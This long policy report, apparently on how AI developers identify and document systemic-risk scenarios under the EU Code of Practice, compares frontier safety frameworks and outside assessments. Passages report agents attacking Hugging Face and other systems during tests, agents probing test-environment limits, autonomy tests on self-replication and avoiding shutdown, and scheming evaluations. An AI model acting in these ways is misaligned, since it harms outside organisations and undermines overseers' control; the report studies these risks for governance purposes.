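| Literature reviews | Good: OpenAI promised to follow research, and Anthropic drew on public research in 2024 |
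| Market analyses, for instance of other models' abilities | Weak: Anthropic consulted other companies but described no review of their models |
| Reviews of training data | None on record for finding risks; OpenAI mentioned removing data as a safeguard |
| Historical incident data | Partial: RAND used a terrorism database, and OpenAI cited past attacks when it designed its trial |
| Forecasts of general trends | Good: OpenAI promised forecasts, and Anthropic consulted forecasters |
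| Expert interviews or panels | Strong: Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, and advice to several developers |
| Interviews, surveys or consultations with lay people | Weak: Naver cited public concern, and OpenAI held an open contest |

Samwald and colleagues introduce the list with "such as", so the methods on it are examples, and signatories can choose their methods as long as the breadth and depth of the search suit the risk. A provider does not break the Code merely by never surveying the public, though the omission would be harder to defend for some risks than for others. Virologists can say a great deal about pathogens without asking the public, but a provider that wants to know whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent should probably talk to some of them. The Code mentions vulnerable groups in its description of this method, and no early developer is known to have consulted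 them about which risks to track.

Historical data also have limits. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02% (their report mistakenly gives 0.0001%). The median number of deaths was zero. These figures alone would put biological weapons near the bottom of a list of threats, but some past attackers, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, failed because they did not understand the organism they were using, and a model might remove that obstacle. A database records how often people succeeded with the tools they had, so a provider needs experts or experiments to judge what a new tool would change.

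The Code treats "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves people's performance, as a form of model evaluation under Measure 3.2, so trials like OpenAI's do not belong on this list. That classification makes sense for the provider whose model was tested. For other providers, a published trial of a rival's model is part of the literature, and perhaps information about a similar model. RAND's study is less useful as evidence about similar models because it does not name the two models it used, so a provider cannot tell how closely they resemble its own.

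The Code also requires signatories to use what they learn from model-independent sources when they design their evaluations. For example, the finding that novices struggle more with laboratory work than with written plans is a reason to test a new model on photographs of failed experiments as well as on exam questions. In 2023 and 2024, developers did this at their own discretion.

### Incidents and near misses

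Before 2025, the public record of incidents came mostly from developers' reports on misuse of their own products. In February 2024 OpenAI announced it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had used its models for research, translation and fixing code. In October it said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive or malicious operations since the start of the year.

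These reports gave some support to the decision to track cyber attacks and persuasion, and they recorded real behaviour, which laboratory tests can only imitate. But the company chose which cases to publish. The cases also involved people misusing a released product, so they provided little evidence about harm a model might cause on its own or before release.

The Code's duty on incidents is broader because it also covers near misses, accidents without a malicious user, and events involving similar models from other companies. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to watch for misuse but made no specific promise to study other companies' accidents. Anthropic came somewhat closer in July 2023, when it was piloting a process for developers and others to tell each other about risks they had found and possible remedies. The process was voluntary and did not require anyone who received a warning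 to reconsider their own risks.

Samwald and colleagues also suggest ways to find incidents that a provider might otherwise miss, such as searching known malware for signs of a model's use, recording breaches of usage rules and their outcomes, and monitoring model reasoning that is hidden from users. According to the recitals, this work has to start early because the information that could explain an incident is often scattered across an organisation and may be lost or overwritten before anyone realises that it matters.

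### What the Hugging Face break-in means for other providers

The July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, shows how the duty works. Suppose another provider sells a model that can write and run code for hours without supervision, and has had no such incident.

The provider first has to decide whether its model is similar to OpenAI's. It can compare the two models' published abilities and uses, but it has much less information about their tendencies. It might argue that its own model has never tried to attack anyone, but that argument weakened within weeks, when Anthropic disclosed Claude's attacks during Anthropic's own tests. Two companies had the same kind of accident with different models, which suggests that the cause may lie in how developers generally build and test agents.

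The incident would probably not add a risk to the provider's list, which already includes cyber offence and loss of control, but it would change the account of how the harm could happen. Threat models for cyber attacks usually start with a criminal or a hostile state that wants a model's help. There was no such attacker at Hugging Face. The harm occurred during a test and affected an organisation that had not agreed to take part. A provider whose only cyber scenario involves a criminal customer would therefore have to consider adding one in which its own agents attack an outside organisation's computers during an assigned task.

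A developer would also have to check whether agents can reach the internet from its test environment, whether they ever try to get around restrictions to complete a task, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop them. If an engineer once found an agent probing the limits of its test environment and shut it down, that may count as a near miss.

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its whole framework if an incident involving a similar model is likely to indicate that the risks of one of its own models are unacceptable. A provider could reasonably decide that this duty does not apply if its agents run on machines with no outside connection, but that would be harder to argue if it runs hundreds of agents with internet access.

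This depends on providers hearing about each other's accidents. The Hugging Face case became public because it had a victim outside the company. If a provider contains a near miss within its own systems, others may not hear of it and so cannot take it into account. The AI Office can pass on warnings, but what providers tell it is confidential, so it may have to leave out the details that would help another provider recognise the same weakness.

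## How were harm scenarios documented?

Tests, expert advice and accident reports give a developer raw material. To use it, somebody has to write down how a particular harm could come about. A usable scenario has four elements:

- an actor, such as a criminal group or a careless customer;
- a route to harm, meaning the steps that lead from the actor to the victims;
- a capability of the model that removes an obstacle on that route;
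- the harm itself, with its scale.

Each element of a scenario has a practical use. Testers need to know the actor's skill and budget because they have to imitate that actor. The route shows where a safeguard could interrupt the attack. The capability is what evaluators should measure, and the scale of the harm determines whether the scenario belongs in a framework for catastrophes. "A terrorist uses AI to make a weapon" is of very little use to an engineer because it names only an actor and a kind of harm.

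In accident scenarios, where nobody intends the harm, the model takes the actor's place, and the obstacle it removes may be a restriction its developer imposed.

### Thresholds and scenarios

In 2023 and 2024, developers mostly published capability thresholds, which describe how capable a model is. These are easy to mistake for scenarios, which describe what somebody, or the model itself, might do with that capability.

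A model reaches the cyber tier in METR's example framework by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories could run this test and agree on the result, but the result wouldn't show how the model could cause harm. METR's rationale is that such a model could automate attacks that now need teams of skilled people, making destructive attacks frequent enough to overwhelm existing defences. METR identifies an obstacle to attacks (the shortage of skilled people) and a general kind of harm, but not an actor or a particular route to that harm.

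Thresholds and scenarios also don't match one to one. The ability to find flaws in software could help an extortionist, a spy, or an AI agent trying to get out of its test environment. One scenario may also require several abilities. A model with moderate skill at both hacking and deception might help a fraudster more than a model that is excellent at only one of them, yet stay below the threshold for each. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, and said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency. A developer who has written only thresholds has no obvious place to record such combinations.

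Scenarios can also justify excluding a risk. METR's template excludes nuclear weapons from its CBRN tier because a model could not overcome the extreme difficulty of acquiring nuclear material.

### What the early frameworks contained

Anthropic's 2023 safety levels describe a model's contribution to harm in general terms. A level 2 model might provide information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. A level 3 model would add to the danger by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". Anthropic did not name the obstacles that these changes would remove. It was more specific about actors, expecting the danger to come first from non-state attackers, including hackers, terrorists and industrial spies. It excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

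For autonomous models, Anthropic described the test in much more detail than the harm. A model would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. The sample tasks included building a simple program that spreads a language-model agent across almost undefended computers. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could gather resources, for instance by fraud, and survive and avoid shutdown. It did not describe how a model that survived would then cause a catastrophe.

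An appendix to the same policy defines a threat model much more fully. Anthropic wanted to establish which actors might attempt an attack and why, what type of attack it would be, which vulnerabilities, methods and targets they would choose, and how likely and serious the result would be. It planned to use these threat models to identify the capabilities that would make those attacks significantly more dangerous, and then to develop tests for those capabilities. But Anthropic was "not yet publishing" its first work of this kind, so the policy showed readers what a threat model should cover without giving them a completed one.

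OpenAI gave each of its risk grades a definition and a short rationale. Its CBRN grades distinguish actors by training:

- At medium, a model helps existing experts to create a known threat, for example with practical know-how, details of suppliers or plans for distribution.
- At high, it helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, or enables an expert to develop a new threat.
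- At critical, it helps anyone at all, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

In its rationale for the "critical" risk level, OpenAI estimated that a new agent on the scale of the most dangerous known ones could cause millions of deaths. The rationale covers the actor, the capability and the harm, but the route to that harm appears only in the examples of help at the "medium" level.

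OpenAI's framework ends with two "Example Scenarios" that illustrate how the company would make its own decisions. In one, OpenAI finds that a new model has reached high risk in persuasion, and its staff, advisory group and leadership agree on safeguards before release. Neither scenario describes anyone using a model to cause harm. The only hostile outsiders mentioned are foreign disinformation groups, which OpenAI considers likely to steal the model.

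OpenAI published a better account of a route to harm a month later, outside its framework. For its biological trial, it divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages so that it could examine where a model helps: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing enough of the agent), formulation and release. The trial's two groups of participants, experts and students, represented two kinds of attacker.

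Google DeepMind wrote a rationale for each of its critical capabilities, and these come closest to short scenarios. One of its cyber thresholds concerns a model that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with limited expertise can already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale. The rationale explains who the attackers are, what limits them now and what would change, but Google DeepMind did not say how many organisations might suffer or how badly.

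Naver named the severe disempowerment of humanity as a harm but did not describe how it could happen. In the passage METR quotes, Magic listed its threat models by name.

| Document | Actor | Route | Capability | Harm and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Non-state attackers | Not published | General for misuse, detailed tests for autonomy | One figure for all catastrophes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | By level of training, for CBRN | Hints only | Detailed, in four grades | Stated for some critical grades |
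| OpenAI's biological trial, 2024 | Experts and students as stand-ins | Five stages | Accuracy and completeness of plans | None set |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Usually amateurs or experts | A sentence or two | Detailed | Described without figures |

The developers documented capabilities best, probably because a threshold has to be testable and a company can test its own model but has much less access to criminals and their victims. These reasons do less to excuse the gap in the second column, since OpenAI's five stages show that a company could describe a route to harm in general terms without teaching anyone to follow it.

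### Anthropic's requirement of October 2024

Anthropic's revised policy contains the most complete requirement of any early framework. For each capability threshold, the company had to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, which it defined as combinations of "actors (if relevant), attack pathways, model capability bottlenecks, and types of harms". These match the four elements above, except that Anthropic did not ask for the scale of the harm in each case. The company also had to make the case that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk.

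That last demand is hard to meet because it concerns scenarios the company has left out. Anthropic also put the burden of proof on itself. If it could not make the required showing, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. This rule creates the right incentive, because a company that neglects its scenarios has to do more work.

The requirement was the most demanding documentation rule of the period, but it applied only to models that needed a comprehensive assessment, either because they were notably more capable than the last model assessed or because six months of improvements had accumulated. It also covered only risks with a capability threshold. Cyber operations had no threshold, so the requirement did not cover them, although they were one of the most widely recognised risks.

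Anthropic required itself to do more threat modelling once a model had crossed a threshold. Before releasing such a model, it had to map how an adversary could misuse the deployed product to catastrophic effect, and keep that map up to date. To protect the model from theft, it had to follow good computer security practice and relate the threats to its sensitive assets and the possible lines of attack. It listed potential thieves, including activists, organised criminals and its own employees.

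Under Anthropic's policy, the results of the initial mapping went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Before deploying the model, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish key materials with sensitive information removed, so outsiders might never see a complete scenario, although they could read the requirement in full.

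### A cyber threshold turned into a scenario

A model reaches OpenAI's "high" grade for cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and demonstrate how to exploit them. It also qualifies if it can carry out a whole operation of this kind from a detailed strategy. OpenAI reasons that such exploits are scarce and that a model able to produce them would help attackers at many skill levels.

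A provider could build the following scenario on that threshold. The group, the target and the figures are invented.

| Element | In OpenAI's threshold and rationale | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Attackers of many skill levels | A criminal group that is experienced in extortion but has nobody who can find new software flaws |
| Route | None | The group uses the model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals share, enters their networks, locks patient records and demands payment |
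| Capability | Finding and demonstrating valuable exploits | The same ability, which replaces a specialist the group could not recruit |
| Harm | More or better attacks | Forty hospitals in several countries cancel operations for two weeks, patients die, and the damage reaches hundreds of millions of euros |

The provider can use the scenario to make a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a group attempts the attack in a given year. With the model, it has a 50% chance of obtaining a working exploit, and then a 20% chance of reaching forty hospitals before defenders repair the flaw. The chance of the full harm is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1% a year. If the group had only a 2% chance of obtaining the exploit without the model, the chance of the full harm would be 0.04% a year, so the model makes it 25 times as likely.

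These numbers could be badly wrong, but they show that the threshold covers only the middle figure, the chance of obtaining an exploit. It doesn't measure how many groups would try or how quickly hospitals repair their software. The speed of repairs could matter as much as the model. If the provider warned software makers early enough to cut the group's final chance from 20% to 4%, the yearly risk would fall to 0.2%, even though the model would be just as capable.

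The threshold also does not specify how the group gets access. A group using the public product will meet refusals and monitoring and may lose its account, so the provider needs better detection of misuse. A group with a stolen copy can remove the refusals and is not monitored, so the provider needs better security. OpenAI's framework required both kinds of protection for a "high" model, but a provider with limited time would want to know which one the scenario requires.

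The answer also depends on the actor. A state intelligence service already employs people who can find new flaws, so the model might barely improve its best attack, but it might let the service run fifty operations at once instead of five. One threshold therefore covers two different dangers, and a test designed for the criminals could miss what the model adds for the state.

### What the Code demands and what it leaves open

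The Code adds little on what a scenario should contain. Measure 2.2 requires only that scenarios be "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise, which only restates the term.

The Code is more exact about model theft and serious incidents. A signatory planning its defences against model theft must specify the attackers it expects. The Code defines one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no prior access to the target. After a serious incident, the signatory must report the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the part the model played and the root cause. These are nearly all the elements of a harm scenario, but the Code requires them together only after the harm has happened.

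The drafters could have named the four elements and let signatories explain why one of them did not apply. Anthropic had already taken this approach in 2024, using the words "if relevant". It is compatible with the fair case for leaving the content of scenarios open. A fixed form designed for bioweapons would work badly for loss of control, where there may be no attacker, or for discrimination, where the harm may consist of thousands of small decisions. Methods of risk modelling are also improving, and a detailed form could keep signatories using old ones.

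Later stages cover some of what Measure 2.2 omits. Under Measure 3.3, signatories build their risk modelling on the scenarios. Samwald and colleagues define this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, so signatories have to describe the route to harm by this stage. (Samwald and colleagues avoided the more common term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.) Signatories must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words or figures, which covers its scale. The risk tiers cover the capability.

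The actor is the scenario element with the weakest basis in the Code's text. The definitions of CBRN and cyber risk mention malicious actors, and the standard for misuse tests relies on the scenarios describing some, but no Measure expressly requires a signatory to identify them. The omission is strange, because the hospital example shows how much depends on the actor. A signatory could comply with the wording of Measure 2.2 by writing a paragraph about "malicious users". To object, the AI Office would have to argue that this was not appropriate or that the modelling built on it was not state of the art.

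CSET's judgement that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice is hard to apply to the text of Measure 2.2, because Anthropic had set itself a more specific standard nine months earlier. However, the Code covers more risks. It requires scenarios for all four specified risks, including cyber offence, which Anthropic's mapping duty left out, and harmful manipulation, for which Anthropic had no threshold either.

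Measure 7.3 does not mention scenarios, but it is better read as requiring signatories to include them in the Model Report. The report must include the results of risk identification, together with any information relevant to understanding them, and Commitment 2 makes the development of scenarios one of the two parts of identification. The report must also describe the results of risk modelling, and on a narrower reading a signatory could state only that its modelling found a moderate risk. An AI Office official who received conclusions without scenarios would have good grounds to ask for the scenarios.

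### Scenarios and "similarly safe" models

Scenarios also matter in Appendix 2 of the Code, which lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one with regard to a particular risk. For that risk, the signatory need not give independent evaluators the usual access to the model after release. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also need not update its Model Report every six months.

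The new model must meet three conditions. The signatory must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And there must be no known difference between the models, or other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk.

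A model can meet the other two conditions for the exemption and still fail the one on scenarios. Suppose a provider gives an existing text model a realistic voice. Its benchmark scores stay the same, and the provider believes the total risk of manipulation has not grown, because fewer people will use the voice version. But someone could use the new version to phone elderly voters and impersonate a local official, which was not possible with the text model. If that scenario is materially different, the provider cannot claim the exemption.

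This gives signatories a reason to write vague scenarios. "Someone uses the model to deceive voters" fits both versions equally well, so a provider would miss the difference between them unless it had also described details such as the channel, the victims and the method. The wording partly guards against this because it depends on what a signatory can reasonably foresee, not on what it wrote down. The signatory must also justify in its Model Report how the model meets the conditions.

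The older model in the comparison, which the Code calls a safe reference model, can be one that reached the market before the Code was published. It need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, but the signatory must have sufficient visibility into how it works and no reasonable ground to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A signatory can therefore compare its new model with one from the period of the early frameworks, for which it may never have written the kind of scenarios the Code now requires. It would then have to reconstruct them, because otherwise it could hardly tell whether the new model's scenarios were different.

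### Meta's scenarios and xAI's steps

Meta and xAI published this material differently in two later frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares leading developers' frameworks with Measure 2.1, using the 14 July 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August.

Meta first names catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each. It then asks whether a model would make one of those scenarios possible, and reserves its highest risk category for a model that would "uniquely enable" one. Meta uses these scenarios where most other frameworks use capability thresholds, so readers can see what harm each test is meant to prevent.

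The weak point is the word "uniquely". If companies take their rivals' models into account, two companies with equally dangerous models could each excuse their own by arguing that it isn't unique. Anthropic had seen this problem in 2023 and wrote in a footnote that its baseline for judging a model's added risk should exclude other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

xAI concentrates on the route. For biological and chemical weapons, it identifies critical steps that an attacker would have to complete, from planning and getting hold of materials to laboratory methods, and aims to stop its models from helping with them. This resembles OpenAI's five stages, but xAI uses the steps to decide what its safeguards should block, whereas OpenAI used its stages to measure how much a model helped.

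xAI's list of steps is easier for an engineer to use than Meta's outcomes, because a filter can recognise a request about a particular laboratory method more easily than it can recognise that a catastrophe is coming. But the list gives little information about the attacker or the scale of the damage, and an attacker may need help with a step that is not on it. Meta's approach is better for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and xAI's is better for building safeguards after release, so a complete scenario, with both steps and outcomes, would serve both purposes.

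Of the two companies, only xAI has signed the chapter containing Measure 2.2, which commits signatories to writing scenarios. A company's willingness to publish scenarios evidently doesn't depend on having made that commitment.

### How much detail to publish

A detailed scenario can help attackers and may also reveal trade secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do or how a company's safeguards detect misuse. In 2023, Anthropic planned to share as much as was useful and safe with relevant parties, including those facing similar deployment decisions.

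These reasons weigh against publishing the scenarios, but hardly against writing them down or showing them to a regulator. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions. The public may get only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

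This arrangement has two problems. Signatories may redact a report where national security laws require it, and those laws are most likely to apply to the most serious scenarios. An American company that had studied nuclear weapons with its government's help might be unable to show the AI Office its findings. The Office would also hold most leading developers' detailed accounts of possible attacks, making it an attractive target for spies. The Code allows the Office to specify a sufficiently secure channel for the reports, but they also need protection after they arrive.

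The case for secrecy also varies by element. A company reveals almost nothing sensitive by publishing that it worries about extortionists without technical specialists, or that forty hospitals could lose their records. The route is more sensitive, though OpenAI and xAI have both published one in outline. An attacker would most want to know the exact obstacle and the evidence that a model can remove it. A developer could therefore publish the actor, the harm and a general route for every scenario, and share the rest only with the regulator. Outsiders could then at least notice if a company had never considered an attack on hospitals.

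## How much of the promised threat modelling was done before 2025?

When a developer keeps its threat scenarios private, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it wrote any. The public evidence for 2023 and 2024 comes from developers' own admissions, the documents they released with new models, and a few independent assessments. Most of it concerns testing, which is easier to document than the threat modelling that should come before it.

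### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance when it replaced its first policy in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company fell short in a few places. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it was unclear how and where it should record changes to its placeholder tests. In some evaluations, Anthropic might also have got slightly better results from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk.

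"Slightly" may be too mild. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the new policy, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", meaning the tests had not brought out the model's full abilities. The employee added that the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that Anthropic had also broken a promise to publish a fuller list of its level 3 security measures after RAND released a report on the subject. The report came out in May 2024, but the list never appeared.

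None of the shortfalls Anthropic admitted concerns threat modelling. This is weak evidence that it did all the threat modelling it had promised, because its first policy set hardly any deadlines for that work. Anthropic promised threat models for "the near future", so it would be hard to show that they were late.

Anthropic's progress report of May 2024, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives more detail. Two teams were working on threat models to decide which capabilities would require level 3 safeguards, match those safeguards to the right risks, and find capabilities for which they would be insufficient. The teams had consulted experts in many specialities and found reasonable disagreement about which risks to prioritise, even for CBRN weapons. Putting numbers on the threat models had helped them choose between scenarios.

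The same report contains the clearest public example from the period of a threat model changing what a developer did. Anthropic had concluded that the most likely way to lose a model was through an employee's compromised device. It therefore prioritised requiring more than one person to authorise access to its models and limiting how long that access lasts.

But Anthropic also wrote that there was "a serious need for further threat modeling" and that its own was "likely incomplete", particularly for autonomous and misaligned models. Eight months after the first policy, the work was under way but far from finished. Progress on cyber attacks was slow. Anthropic was already testing its models' hacking abilities in March 2024, but in October, thirteen months after promising threat models for cyber attacks, it still could not say where the threshold should be.

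Anthropic also made rough forecasts. Staff estimated that, with three more months of work on drawing out Claude 3 Opus's abilities, the model would have a 30% chance of reaching the warning level for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the CBRN tests, and 5% for cyber. One forecaster later explained that they had been thinking of tests Anthropic had not yet designed, while colleagues might have been thinking of the existing ones. The estimates may therefore combine answers to two different questions.

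Anthropic's demanding rule on mapping threat models took effect on 15 October 2024, only eleven weeks before the end of the period. It is evidence of what the company intended to do, but hardly of established practice.

### What OpenAI's scorecards recorded

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reported that OpenAI had tested the model in the four risk categories it set in 2023 and had separately asked outsiders to look for new risks.

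The scorecard covers only the tests. In the cybersecurity tests, GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges. It solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In the autonomy tests, it failed all 100 attempts at full tasks involved in replicating itself. In the biological threat tests, experts and novices answered questions about the same five stages as in OpenAI's January trial.

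These tests are good evidence that OpenAI had done some threat modelling, at least in biology, where writing the questions required knowing what an attacker would do at each stage. They don't show how OpenAI had looked for other risks, and the scorecard has no entry for a danger outside the four categories.

OpenAI searched for new risks in a separate exercise. It gave more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. It asked them to explore what the model could do and to assess new risks, especially from its ability to hold spoken conversations. In the first of four phases, ten people tried single exchanges with an early version, and in the last, 65 people used near-final versions in real time on a phone.

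OpenAI then turned many of the findings into measurements and built safeguards. For example, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it suddenly says "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI built a classifier that blocks output in any voice other than the approved ones. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

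This was an open search, and it resembles the Code's identification process more closely than anything on the scorecard does. It found that the model could copy a user's voice without being asked, which few people listing risks at a desk would have thought of. But the search concentrated on the new features of one product, and most of the harms it covered were far less severe than those in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not report whether anyone had considered making any of the findings a fifth category in that framework.

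Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o. METR ran 77 tasks that a model would need to master before it could spread by itself or speed up AI research. Apollo Research tested for "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming. The scorecard had no separate rating for scheming. Both organisations did this work after OpenAI had released the model's text version, so their findings could not have influenced that release. A critic's commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, calls the arrangement better than nothing and adds that OpenAI had reportedly rushed its own evaluations.

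OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 used the same four categories. It rated the model medium risk for CBRN and persuasion, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to use the shorter list of April 2025.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had not publicly announced any new risk category from its promised search for "unknown unknowns". The company may have found nothing severe enough, its leadership may have rejected proposed categories, or it may have barely searched. Outsiders cannot tell which, because any reports stayed inside the company. The critic also notes that the Preparedness team, which was responsible for the search, had recently lost its leader and moved into another part of OpenAI. The team may therefore have had little time for open-ended work.

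### The other three developers

When Google DeepMind announced its framework in May 2024, it planned to implement it fully by early 2025. Its tests of Gemini models in March 2024 show that it was already doing some of the work. The public record does not appear to show how much of the framework it had put into effect by December.

Even less is known about Naver and Magic, which both published promises but are not known to have published accounts of how they carried them out. Almost all the evidence of what developers did in this period therefore concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of it is self-reported.

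### A comparison with British government guidance

The first detailed outside assessment came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with October 2023 guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They chose Anthropic because its policy was the first of its kind and an earlier review had ranked the company highest on this part of the guidance.

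The guidance lists 27 practices. The four researchers each independently picked the six they thought any such policy needed in order to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the practices that at least half of them had chosen and merged two on risk thresholds, which left seven. They then wrote an assessment of how well Anthropic's policy met each one, without scores.

They recommended that other companies copy Anthropic's combination of tests and forecasts, and its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. They found Anthropic's policy weaker on monitoring after release, telling governments about dangers, and independent checks.

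Anderson-Samways and colleagues mainly criticised how much risk Anthropic would accept. One of Anthropic's tentative thresholds for level 4 was the point at which misuse of AI in a field became as dangerous as all other misuse in that field. They cited an estimate that the existing risk of a biological catastrophe is about 1 in 100 a year, so a model could add nearly another 1 in 100 before it reached the threshold. Other industries and governments typically set the maximum risk of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. Even the most lenient of these limits is a hundred times stricter than this threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called their own proposed limits very tentative, and the estimate for biological catastrophe is highly uncertain.

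The comparison is less useful for risk identification, because none of the seven practices directly concerns how a company decides which risks to look for. The nearest finding is that Anthropic's risk types were too broad, because "misuse" covered both biological and cyber attacks and the policy set no separate limit for either. Anthropic had promised to work on this, and its documentation for Claude 3, in March 2024, already reported separate tests for biology, cyber attacks and autonomy. The researchers had little reason to examine whether these three fields were the right ones, since they considered only the practices they thought essential to a scaling policy.

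### SaferAI's two assessments

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has assessed developers more broadly. It based its 2024 ratings on everything a company had published, including system cards and research. For its second assessment, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a system card may describe something a company did once, and that counting all publications would favour large companies because they publish more. The change made the comparison fairer but excluded most of the evidence about what companies actually do.

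SaferAI also criticised Anthropic's revised policy in October 2024. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued, in comments quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with vague ones. For example, it had replaced the pass mark on a set of autonomy tasks with a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do an entry-level researcher's job or speed up progress dramatically. Others replied that the old tasks were only examples, which Anthropic had always expected to change. One participant also thought the new security standard was more specific than the old one about which attackers to defend against and how to model the threats. The revision looks like an improvement, at least on threat modelling.

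The 2025 study assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One or two researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others checked the results for consistency. Stelling and colleagues recorded their reasoning and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see why it lost marks.

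The median score for risk identification is 16%, which on the study's scale lies between barely acknowledging a practice and partly addressing it. OpenAI has the highest score, at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver share the lowest, at 7%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion would score 47%, about three times the median.

Several details match the early frameworks. Most companies track two to four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, score above 10% for explaining why they left others out. Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) score highest on risk modelling because they publish scenarios or steps that could lead to harm. No company publishes the probability and severity of the scenarios it has modelled, and none scores above 10% for using its outside testers' findings to update its risk models.

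Every company scores 10% or less for having a process to discover kinds of risk it has not yet identified. Amazon and G42 mention that testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search designed to find such risks.

That result covers only open-ended testing. A separate criterion, which Stelling and colleagues placed under risk treatment, covers the search for new risks after a model's release. Meta and Cohere each score 50% on it, and Meta scores 75% for a related commitment to add new risks to its assessments. Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on the search itself, so the overall results are poor, but some companies have written about unknown risks.

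### Reading the scores backwards

Most of the texts the study scored date from 2025, so it is a less direct guide to 2024 than its subject suggests. Of the five companies with early frameworks, only Naver and Magic were likely scored on their original documents.

| Developer | Risk identification score | Text scored | Value as evidence about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 2025 revision | Weak: the selection criteria were new and the list had changed |
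| Anthropic | 26% | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Fairly good: it kept the mapping rule of October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 2025 revision | Weak: manipulation and misalignment were additions |
| Magic | 12% | Probably the 2024 original | Good, if so |
| Naver | 7% | Probably the 2024 original | Good, if so |

Google DeepMind's 2024 text would probably have scored lower, though this may not be true of other companies' 2024 texts. It gets credit in the study as the only company to cover all four kinds of risk SaferAI suggests, and in 2024 it did not yet cover manipulation.

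For OpenAI, the assumption may be wrong on the criterion that matters most here, discovering new kinds of risk. Its 2023 framework promised to search for "unknown unknowns", but SaferAI gave the 2025 revision no more than 10% on this criterion. Unless SaferAI was unusually strict, OpenAI promised more in 2023 than in 2025. Stelling and colleagues find more generally that some companies have weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

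The 2025 texts are also going out of date. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### What a low score means

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, so its scores can understate or overstate what they did. Stelling and colleagues give examples of both. Anthropic described open-ended testing by outsiders in a 2022 research paper, but received no credit for it because its framework does not mention the practice and it may have been a single experiment. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

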